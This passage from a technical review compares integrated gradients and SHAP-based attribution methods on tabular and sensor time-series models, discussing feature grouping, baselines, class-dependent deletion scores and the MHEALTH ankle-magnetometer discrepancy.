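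The attributions explained the classifier's output, but the test measured the language model's choice of words. A feature can matter to one and not the other, so the attributions could have described the classifier accurately despite these low numbers. Still, the two rankings agreed with each other much more than either did with the measured effects, which is a reason not to treat agreement between methods as proof.

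### Evidence for each pair

The table lists the studies that ran at least two of the three methods on tabular features, counting DeepLIFT as a substitute for DeepSHAP.

| Study | Model | Methods | Reference input | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *XAI-Units* | Handcrafted and trained networks | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP | Mostly zeros | Error against known attributions | First two nearly equal; KernelSHAP worse in four of six tests |
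| Katakam, synthetic data | Networks with four hidden layers | DeepSHAP, integrated gradients | 200 rows for DeepSHAP; training mean for integrated gradients | Rank correlation with known attributions | DeepSHAP ahead on all three tasks |
| Katakam, real data | Same design | Same | Same | ROAR | Each ahead on one dataset |
| Guo and colleagues | Small networks | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP | Zeros for the first two | Average rank over ten scores | Integrated gradients ahead on one task, DeepLIFT on the other |
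| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Chains of models | DeepSHAP, KernelSHAP | Background set for DeepSHAP | Deletion test | Similar quality; DeepSHAP about ten times faster |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Classifier with one hidden layer | DeepSHAP, integrated gradients | 100 rows for DeepSHAP; their mean for integrated gradients | Correlation with measured effects | 0.279 and 0.278 |

The most direct recent evidence is on DeepSHAP and integrated gradients. It favours DeepSHAP on synthetic data and neither method on other data, but in both studies the two methods used different reference inputs.

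*XAI-Units* and Guo and colleagues also compared KernelSHAP with integrated gradients directly. KernelSHAP probably had too few coalitions in both studies, so its poor results are weak evidence of how it performs with enough of them. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, avoided this problem by comparing integrated gradients with the baseline Shapley value that KernelSHAP estimates. Using simulated tables and ReLU networks, they described common situations in which the two agree and others in which they differ. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues don't show whether SHAP or integrated gradients is better, because both performed close to the level of guessing.

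The only direct comparison of KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP on tabular data is the 2021 test by DeepSHAP's developers. *IG2* (2024), which introduces another variant of integrated gradients, compares all three methods, but the results given here are for photographs. KernelSHAP did best on the insertion test, scoring 0.56 against 0.54 for DeepSHAP and 0.48 for integrated gradients. It did worst on the deletion test, where lower scores are better, with 0.27 against about 0.21 for the other two. DeepSHAP again used a sampled background set, while the other two methods used a black image.

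None of these tabular studies both used the same background set for all three methods and gave KernelSHAP enough coalitions to be exact. With ten features and one baseline, exact KernelSHAP would take about a thousand model runs per prediction.

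## What comparisons on sensor data have found

Networks that process sensor data usually receive a window of readings instead of a single table row. MHEALTH, a public dataset for activity recognition, contains recordings of ten volunteers who wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle during twelve activities, such as walking, cycling and lying down. *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, divides the recordings into ten-second windows. Each window has 11,500 features, because it contains 50 readings per second on 23 channels.

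Readings a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network can depend heavily on a stretch of signal but very little on any single reading in it. For example, if a model outputs the average of ten consecutive readings that are all 2, and the baseline is 0, each reading gets an attribution of only 0.2, and the ten attributions add up to 2.

### Single readings, segments or whole sensors

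The user therefore has to choose what counts as a feature when dividing up the prediction. For KernelSHAP, which can treat a group of readings as one feature, this choice also determines how much computation is needed. The table shows the computation for one MHEALTH window, with 100 background windows and the SHAP library's default number of coalitions.

| Unit | Number of units | Coalitions | Coalitions per unit | Model evaluations |
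|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 11,500 | 25,048 | 2 | 2,504,800 |
| Half a second of one sensor | 160 | 2,368 | 15 | 236,800 |
| Half a second of all sensors | 20 | 2,088 | 104 | 208,800 |
| Whole sensor | 8 | 254 (all) | 32 | 25,400 |

The eight sensors are three accelerometers, two gyroscopes, two magnetometers and an electrocardiogram (ECG), each with two or three channels. When each sensor is treated as a single feature, KernelSHAP can calculate exact Shapley values with about a hundredth of the computation needed for a rough estimate for single readings.

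Grouping attributions by sensor hides how they vary over time. In the MHEALTH study, integrated gradients assigned the highest attributions to the middle of the window for arm raises and forward bends, which is when the movement took place. For nearly every activity, the attributions also rose over the last five to ten readings. This rise reflects the network's design rather than how people move, because the network is recurrent and classifies the window from its final state.

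Opposite effects within a sensor also cancel. If one reading raises an additive model's output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, their sensor's total is 0. The MHEALTH study avoids this for integrated gradients by averaging the absolute values of the readings' attributions, which gives 3. But it computes Shapley values for each sensor as a whole, so opposite effects still cancel there, and the two rankings measure slightly different things.

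Grouping can also change how credit is divided between sensors. Suppose a fall detector multiplies two ankle readings and one wrist reading, all of which are 1 in the window and 0 in the baseline. If the three readings are separate features, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the ankle gets 2/3 in total. If the two ankle readings form one unit, the ankle and the wrist get 1/2 each. A designer deciding whether to include an ankle sensor probably wants the grouped values, because the device will have either all of the sensor's channels or none.

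Integrated gradients doesn't require this choice in advance. It computes attributions for all the readings together, and the user can add up these attributions by segment or by sensor afterwards. In the fall detector, the ankle gets 2/3 however the user groups the readings.

### The lack of a neutral signal

The usual baseline for a sensor window is all zeros, but what this represents depends on whether the channels are standardised. In raw data, an accelerometer at rest registers gravity, so zero on all three axes corresponds to free fall. On standardised channels, an all-zeros window resembles a person holding still in an average posture. The MHEALTH study standardises its channels but interprets the zero baseline as the absence of a signal.

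With a zero baseline, integrated gradients computes gradients on scaled-down copies of the window, so halfway along the path every swing of the leg is half as large. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object in *TIMING* that these copies may be unlike anything in the training data, which can make their gradients unreliable. They also object that, because all the readings shrink together, the method never tests how the model responds when the relationship between earlier and later readings breaks down.

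Using the average window as the baseline doesn't help much. Steps in different walking windows don't line up, so averaging many windows gives a nearly flat line.

Real windows make more natural references, but KernelSHAP then has to splice them with the window being explained. If it keeps a random half of a channel's 100 readings and takes the rest from a background window, the signal switches between the two windows about 50 times. With ten segments of ten readings each, it switches only four or five times on average. Treating each sensor as a single feature avoids switches within a channel, but can combine ankle readings from running with wrist readings from rest. Grouping readings therefore keeps the altered windows more realistic and also reduces computation.

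### Nine methods on six datasets

Ismail and colleagues reported in 2020 that attribution methods generally failed to identify importance over time reliably on synthetic series with known important features. In *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), Löffler, Lai and colleagues tested nine methods on real data, including integrated gradients and KernelSHAP. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on six classification datasets and scored each method on five properties.

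Two tests measured faithfulness. One replaced the readings with the highest attributions by their average value at that moment, and the other replaced a whole stretch around the reading with the highest attribution. The methods' ranking depended on the test. Grad-CAM, which highlights stretches of the signal using the network's last convolutional layer, did best on the first and comparatively poorly on the second.

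Integrated gradients scored below average on the first faithfulness test, while KernelSHAP was close to average overall. Both did well on the randomisation check. Integrated gradients gave similar attributions to different windows of the same class, but KernelSHAP's attributions varied a good deal. KernelSHAP was relatively robust to small changes in the input.

Integrated gradients did badly on the fifth property, which compares the attributions for the most likely class with those for the least likely one. Löffler and colleagues found the two sets too similar and suspected a bias from the baseline. But the result also depends on which output the software explained. The probabilities in a two-class network sum to 1, so integrated gradients must give them exactly opposite attributions, which is the best possible result on this test. Integrated gradients still scored low on FordB, which has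 two classes. This suggests that the test used the network's outputs before they were converted to probabilities, or ignored the signs of the attributions.

KernelSHAP probably sampled too few coalitions. The software divided each series into 50 segments and sampled 1,000 coalitions, less than half the SHAP library's current default of 2,148 for 50 features. In series of 150 readings, each group of three neighbouring readings shared one attribution. Integrated gradients used 60 steps from an all-zeros baseline.

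Löffler and colleagues also scored random attributions for one network on FordB. These did well on the randomisation check, as expected, and got a relatively high score of 0.57 on the first faithfulness test. A good result on either test is therefore weak evidence that a method is good.

The training method also affected the faithfulness scores. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, improved the scores measured by replacing single readings. Penalties on large parameters tended to improve the scores measured by replacing whole stretches. Networks trained on FordA with these different methods had accuracies within 1 percent of one another but very different faithfulness scores. The dataset also had a large effect on the scores, while the choice between the two kinds of convolutional network had little effect.

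In a separate test, a network labelled every moment of recordings from an electric screwdriver. KernelSHAP's attributions seemed to fall at random relative to the labelled segments, those of integrated gradients matched the segments poorly, and Grad-CAM's matched them almost perfectly. But this test measures how plausible the attributions look, not how faithfully they reflect what the network used, because a network may need only a few readings in a segment to recognise it.

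### When a score works for only one class

A deletion test can also fail for one class and work for another. Suppose a network has learned to classify a flat signal as "normal". Replacing readings with zeros shifts its prediction for a faulty window towards "normal", which is the change the test is meant to measure. A normal window stays classified as "normal" whichever readings the software replaces, so even correct attributions score near zero.

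In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on four single-channel datasets. They compared five methods, including integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP. Gradient SHAP is another name for expected gradients, so its results are little evidence of how KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP would perform.

Their *degradation score* compares two deletion curves:

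$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(p_i^{\text{least first}} - p_i^{\text{most first}}\bigr)$$

Here pᵢ is the probability of the class after i replacements, starting with either the least or the most important readings. A positive score means the probability fell more when the most important readings were replaced first, and a score of zero means the order made no difference. The class-adjusted version subtracts half the difference between the average scores of the two classes. Baer and colleagues sampled the same number of windows from each class, so with two classes the adjusted score equals the lower of the two class averages.

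The table gives the average score first and the adjusted score second, for one of the two networks, with zeros as the replacement values. ElectricDevices has seven classes, so its adjustment averages the difference over all pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Gradient SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.173 / 0.000 | 0.149 / 0.000 |
| FordB | 0.091 / 0.013 | 0.081 / 0.015 |
| Wafer | 0.079 / 0.009 | 0.050 / 0.036 |
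| ElectricDevices | 0.187 / 0.118 | 0.164 / 0.104 |

On FordA, the average score came entirely from one class. In the other class, deleting the most important readings first had no more effect than deleting the least important first. On Wafer, integrated gradients had the better average score, but Gradient SHAP did better in the weaker class.

The mix of classes can therefore change a benchmark's result even when the quality of the attributions stays the same. If a method scores 0.3 on faulty windows and 0 on normal ones, its average is 0.15 when half the windows are faulty and 0.03 when a tenth are.

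Which method scored higher also depended on the replacement value. With zeros, integrated gradients scored higher on average than Gradient SHAP on all four datasets and both networks. With random noise, it was still ahead on FordA and FordB, but Gradient SHAP was ahead on Wafer and ElectricDevices, again for both networks. On FordA and FordB, Gradient SHAP's scores were negative, so by this measure its ranking of the inputs was worse than no ranking.

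These results don't show whether the test or the attributions are at fault. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, using synthetic series of 150 readings. Each series had a pattern, such as a pulse or a sine wave, placed at random in background noise. The two classes had the same pattern but differed in its strength or length. They tested integrated gradients, plain gradients and removing one reading at a time, but no SHAP method.

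In seven of the eight datasets, the attributions located the pattern more accurately in the class where it was stronger or longer. But deletion scores often favoured the other class, and they correlated only weakly with how accurately the attributions located the pattern.

The known pattern locations are also an imperfect standard. If one class has a sine wave lasting 30 readings and the other has a sine wave lasting 60, a network could recognise the shorter wave partly by the noise that follows it. A faithful attribution would then assign importance to readings outside the pattern, and the location test would count this as an error.

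### A time-aware version of integrated gradients

Jang and colleagues found another fault in deletion tests, which affects methods whose attributions can be positive or negative. Suppose three readings change a prediction by +0.4, −0.4 and +0.1. A method that ranks them by absolute size puts the first two at the top, but removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. A worse method that picks the first and third scores better, because removing those changes the prediction by 0.5.

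Their *cumulative prediction difference* removes one reading at a time, starting with the largest absolute attribution, and adds up the size of each change in the prediction. By this measure, the correct ranking scores 0.8 and the worse one 0.5. But reversing the sign of every attribution would not change the score, and Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative readings can inflate it.

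One study demonstrated the problem on hospital records from MIMIC-III, using a network that predicts whether a patient will die. It removed the 10 percent of readings that integrated gradients ranked highest. When the ranking used the size of the attributions and ignored their signs, 97.4 percent of the predictions stayed the same. When the ranking kept the signs, so that readings with the same direction of effect came first, 85.5 percent stayed the same. Lower is better on this test, so the signed ranking did better. It did worse on the cumulative score, with 0.248 against 0.342.

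They also proposed TIMING, which changes the reference input. It keeps random segments of the window at their actual values while moving the other readings from zero to theirs. It repeats this with different segments and averages each reading's attribution over the cases in which that reading moves. To save time, it draws new segments at each point on the path.

TIMING holds some readings at their actual values while others move from the baseline, which can change the total attribution. In the two-feature example, F(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) at (4, 1) with baseline (0, 0), suppose each feature is a reading that stays at its actual value half the time while the other moves. Feature x1 gets 8/3 when both move and 2 when x2 stays at 1, for an average of 2.33. Feature x2 gets −2/3 when both move and −1 when x1 stays at 4, for an average of −0.83. The attributions sum to 1.5 instead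 of 2. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that TIMING does not satisfy completeness.

The table shows cumulative scores after removing 10 percent of the readings. Higher scores are better. The two replacements gave the same scores on Wafer and Freezer.

| Dataset | Replacement | Gradient SHAP | Integrated gradients | TIMING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity monitoring | Mean | 0.421 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
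| Activity monitoring | Zero | 0.518 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| Boiler | Mean | 0.752 | 0.759 | 1.259 |
| Boiler | Zero | 0.747 | 0.752 | 1.578 |
| Wafer | Either | 0.485 | 0.500 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | Either | 0.397 | 0.405 | 0.409 |
| Hospital records | Mean | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.250 |
| Hospital records | Zero | 0.522 | 0.549 | 0.597 |

Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP perform similarly throughout. Integrated gradients used zeros as its baseline, so replacing values with zeros may favour it. On the activity data, its lead is 0.055 with zeros but 0.027 with means, and on the hospital records it falls slightly behind with means.

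TIMING improved greatly on integrated gradients for the boiler and Wafer data but only slightly elsewhere. Jang and colleagues tested whether the segments matter by comparing TIMING with a version that keeps single readings at random. On the hospital records, with 50 readings removed, integrated gradients scored 0.342, the single-reading version scored up to 0.354, and TIMING scored 0.366. The standard errors were about 0.02, so the ordering is uncertain. TIMING's developers also designed the score on which it leads.

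DeepLIFT, the basis of DeepSHAP, scored only 0.142 in that test, possibly because its basic rules don't cover the multiplications in the gates of the recurrent network used. But on one synthetic dataset, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had almost identical results, so a recurrent network doesn't always cause a large gap between them.

### Faults in a chemical plant

Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, compared integrated gradients with SHAP on the Tennessee Eastman Process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. A long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network identifies the fault from 53 measured and controlled variables. Gravanis and colleagues give the formula for the Shapley value but don't say which SHAP estimator or reference inputs they used.

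They averaged each variable's attributions over the first 100 samples after a fault began, which removes all information about timing. For most faults, both methods highlighted the same variables. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, for instance, both highlighted the reactor temperature, the cooling water's flow and the cooling water's outlet temperature. When the supply of one ingredient failed, both highlighted the valve that controls it.

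The methods disagreed on four faults. One was a random variation in the composition of a feed stream, which the network recognised with 99 percent accuracy:

| Variable | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling water, outlet temperature | 6.37 | 1.60 |
| Reactor cooling water, flow | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Compressor work | −0.18 | 5.04 |
| Separator cooling water, outlet temperature | −0.24 | 2.28 |
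| Stripper temperature | 0.27 | −3.19 |

Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP was more informative here because compressor work and the separator's cooling water deviated further from normal than the two variables that integrated gradients ranked highest. They argue that the largest deviations in a controlled plant should occur close to the root cause.

This supports SHAP as a guide to the fault, but it doesn't show that SHAP described the network better. A network can detect a fault from a side effect far from its cause, and a faithful attribution would then give a high score to the side effect. Gravanis and colleagues could have tested whether the network used compressor work by replacing it with values from normal operation and running the network again, but they did not.

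The numbers in the table also appear to be standard scores rather than raw attributions. Standard scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the variables, so a slightly negative number means only that a variable was below average. SHAP's −3.19 for stripper temperature is low enough to suggest that this variable counted strongly against the fault, but the discussion of the most important variables leaves it out. The score also implies that the averages used signed attributions, so a variable whose effect changes direction from moment to moment could have an average near zero.

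### The ankle magnetometer

The MHEALTH study did test its network directly, by replacing each sensor's readings with zeros, one sensor at a time, without retraining. The researchers had trained the network on eight volunteers, and it classified windows from the other two with 98.2 percent accuracy. They compared the results of the zeroing test with integrated gradients (50 steps from a zero baseline) and with Shapley value sampling, which adds the sensors in random orders and averages each sensor's contribution.

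| Sensor | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Share of integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle magnetometer | 47.1 | Under 2.5% |
| Wrist accelerometer | 15.8 | 48.6% |
| Ankle accelerometer | 15.2 | 18.2% |
| Chest accelerometer | About 10 | 22.2% |
| Wrist magnetometer | About 10 | Under 2.5% |
| Wrist gyroscope | 3.8 | Under 8% |
| ECG | 0 | 0.6% |
| Ankle gyroscope | −0.2 | Under 8% |

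Removing the ankle magnetometer reduced accuracy by far the most, yet integrated gradients ranked it only sixth. Shapley value sampling ranked the same three accelerometers highest and also placed the magnetometers near the bottom. A designer who relied on either ranking might remove the ankle magnetometer and lose almost half the network's accuracy, including nearly all its ability to recognise jogging. Retraining without that sensor might recover some of the loss, but the study did not test this.

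*Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* explains the discrepancy by describing the magnetometer as a gating signal that contributes little on typical inputs but whose absence disrupts the model's decision. The discrepancy may also arise because integrated gradients divided up the score of one class, while a prediction depends on which class has the highest score.

Suppose jogging scores 10 and running scores 8, and the magnetometer adds 0.3 to jogging and takes 5 away from running. Its attribution for jogging is only 0.3, but without it jogging would score 9.7 and running 13, so the network would predict running instead. Explaining the difference between the two scores would give the magnetometer 5.3. If Shapley value sampling also explained only one class's score, it would miss this effect too, and the agreement between the two methods would not be independent confirmation.

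The samples were also small. The overall integrated gradients ranking used 16 windows for twelve activities, so few could have shown jogging or running, where the magnetometer matters most. When the researchers resampled the windows, the three accelerometers stayed on top, but the middle of the ranking, including the magnetometer's place, was uncertain. The Shapley values used 32 windows, with 20 random sensor orders for each. With one reference, that takes about 160 model runs per window, while 256 runs, one for each combination of the eight sensors, would have given exact values.

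Part of the fall in accuracy may also be due to unfamiliar inputs. Zeroing the magnetometer, for example, creates windows in which the other sensors record running but the magnetometer reads zero.

The researchers found it reassuring that attributions fell mainly on ankle sensors for walking and on chest and wrist sensors for arm movements, as body mechanics would suggest. The overall ranking also looked plausible, with accelerometers first and the ECG last. They learned how much the network depended on the magnetometer from the deletion test, not from knowledge of the body.

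### Where the results conflict

The table covers the studies that ran integrated gradients and at least one SHAP method. *Choose your explanation* (2025) is not included because it compares SHAP with Grad-CAM in activity recognition.

| Study | Network | SHAP method | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löffler and colleagues | Convolutional | KernelSHAP on 50 segments | Five properties | Each better on some |
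| Baer and colleagues, four real datasets | Convolutional | Gradient SHAP | Degradation score | Integrated gradients ahead with zeros; mixed with noise |
| Jang and colleagues | Recurrent | Gradient SHAP; DeepLIFT as a relative of DeepSHAP | Cumulative prediction difference | Integrated gradients usually slightly ahead of Gradient SHAP; DeepLIFT far behind on hospital records |
| Gravanis and colleagues | Recurrent | SHAP, estimator not named | Knowledge of the process | Agreement on most faults; SHAP preferred on a few |
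| *Multi-Method Explainability for Multi-Sensor Wearable HAR* | Recurrent | Shapley value sampling on 8 sensors | Accuracy after removing a sensor | Same top three; both ranked a vital sensor low |

None of these studies names DeepSHAP as its method, and only Löffler and colleagues name KernelSHAP, which they ran with few coalitions. The results therefore provide more evidence about integrated gradients than about the other two methods.

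The studies disagree most clearly on how faithful integrated gradients is. It scored below the average of nine methods in the 2022 benchmark, but Jang and colleagues found it more faithful than all twelve other existing methods they tested on the hospital records. The earlier benchmark replaced readings with their average and tracked the probability of one class. Jang and colleagues replaced readings with zero, which was also the baseline for integrated gradients, and their score counted changes in either direction. The two studies also tested different networks and compared integrated gradients with mostly different methods.

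The studies by Jang and by Baer both include the Wafer dataset, so we can compare their results on it. On Wafer, integrated gradients beat Gradient SHAP on the cumulative score, and also on the degradation score when the replacement values were zeros. When the replacement values were noise, integrated gradients had the worse degradation score (−0.098 versus 0.177 for Gradient SHAP), although the network and the attributions were the same.
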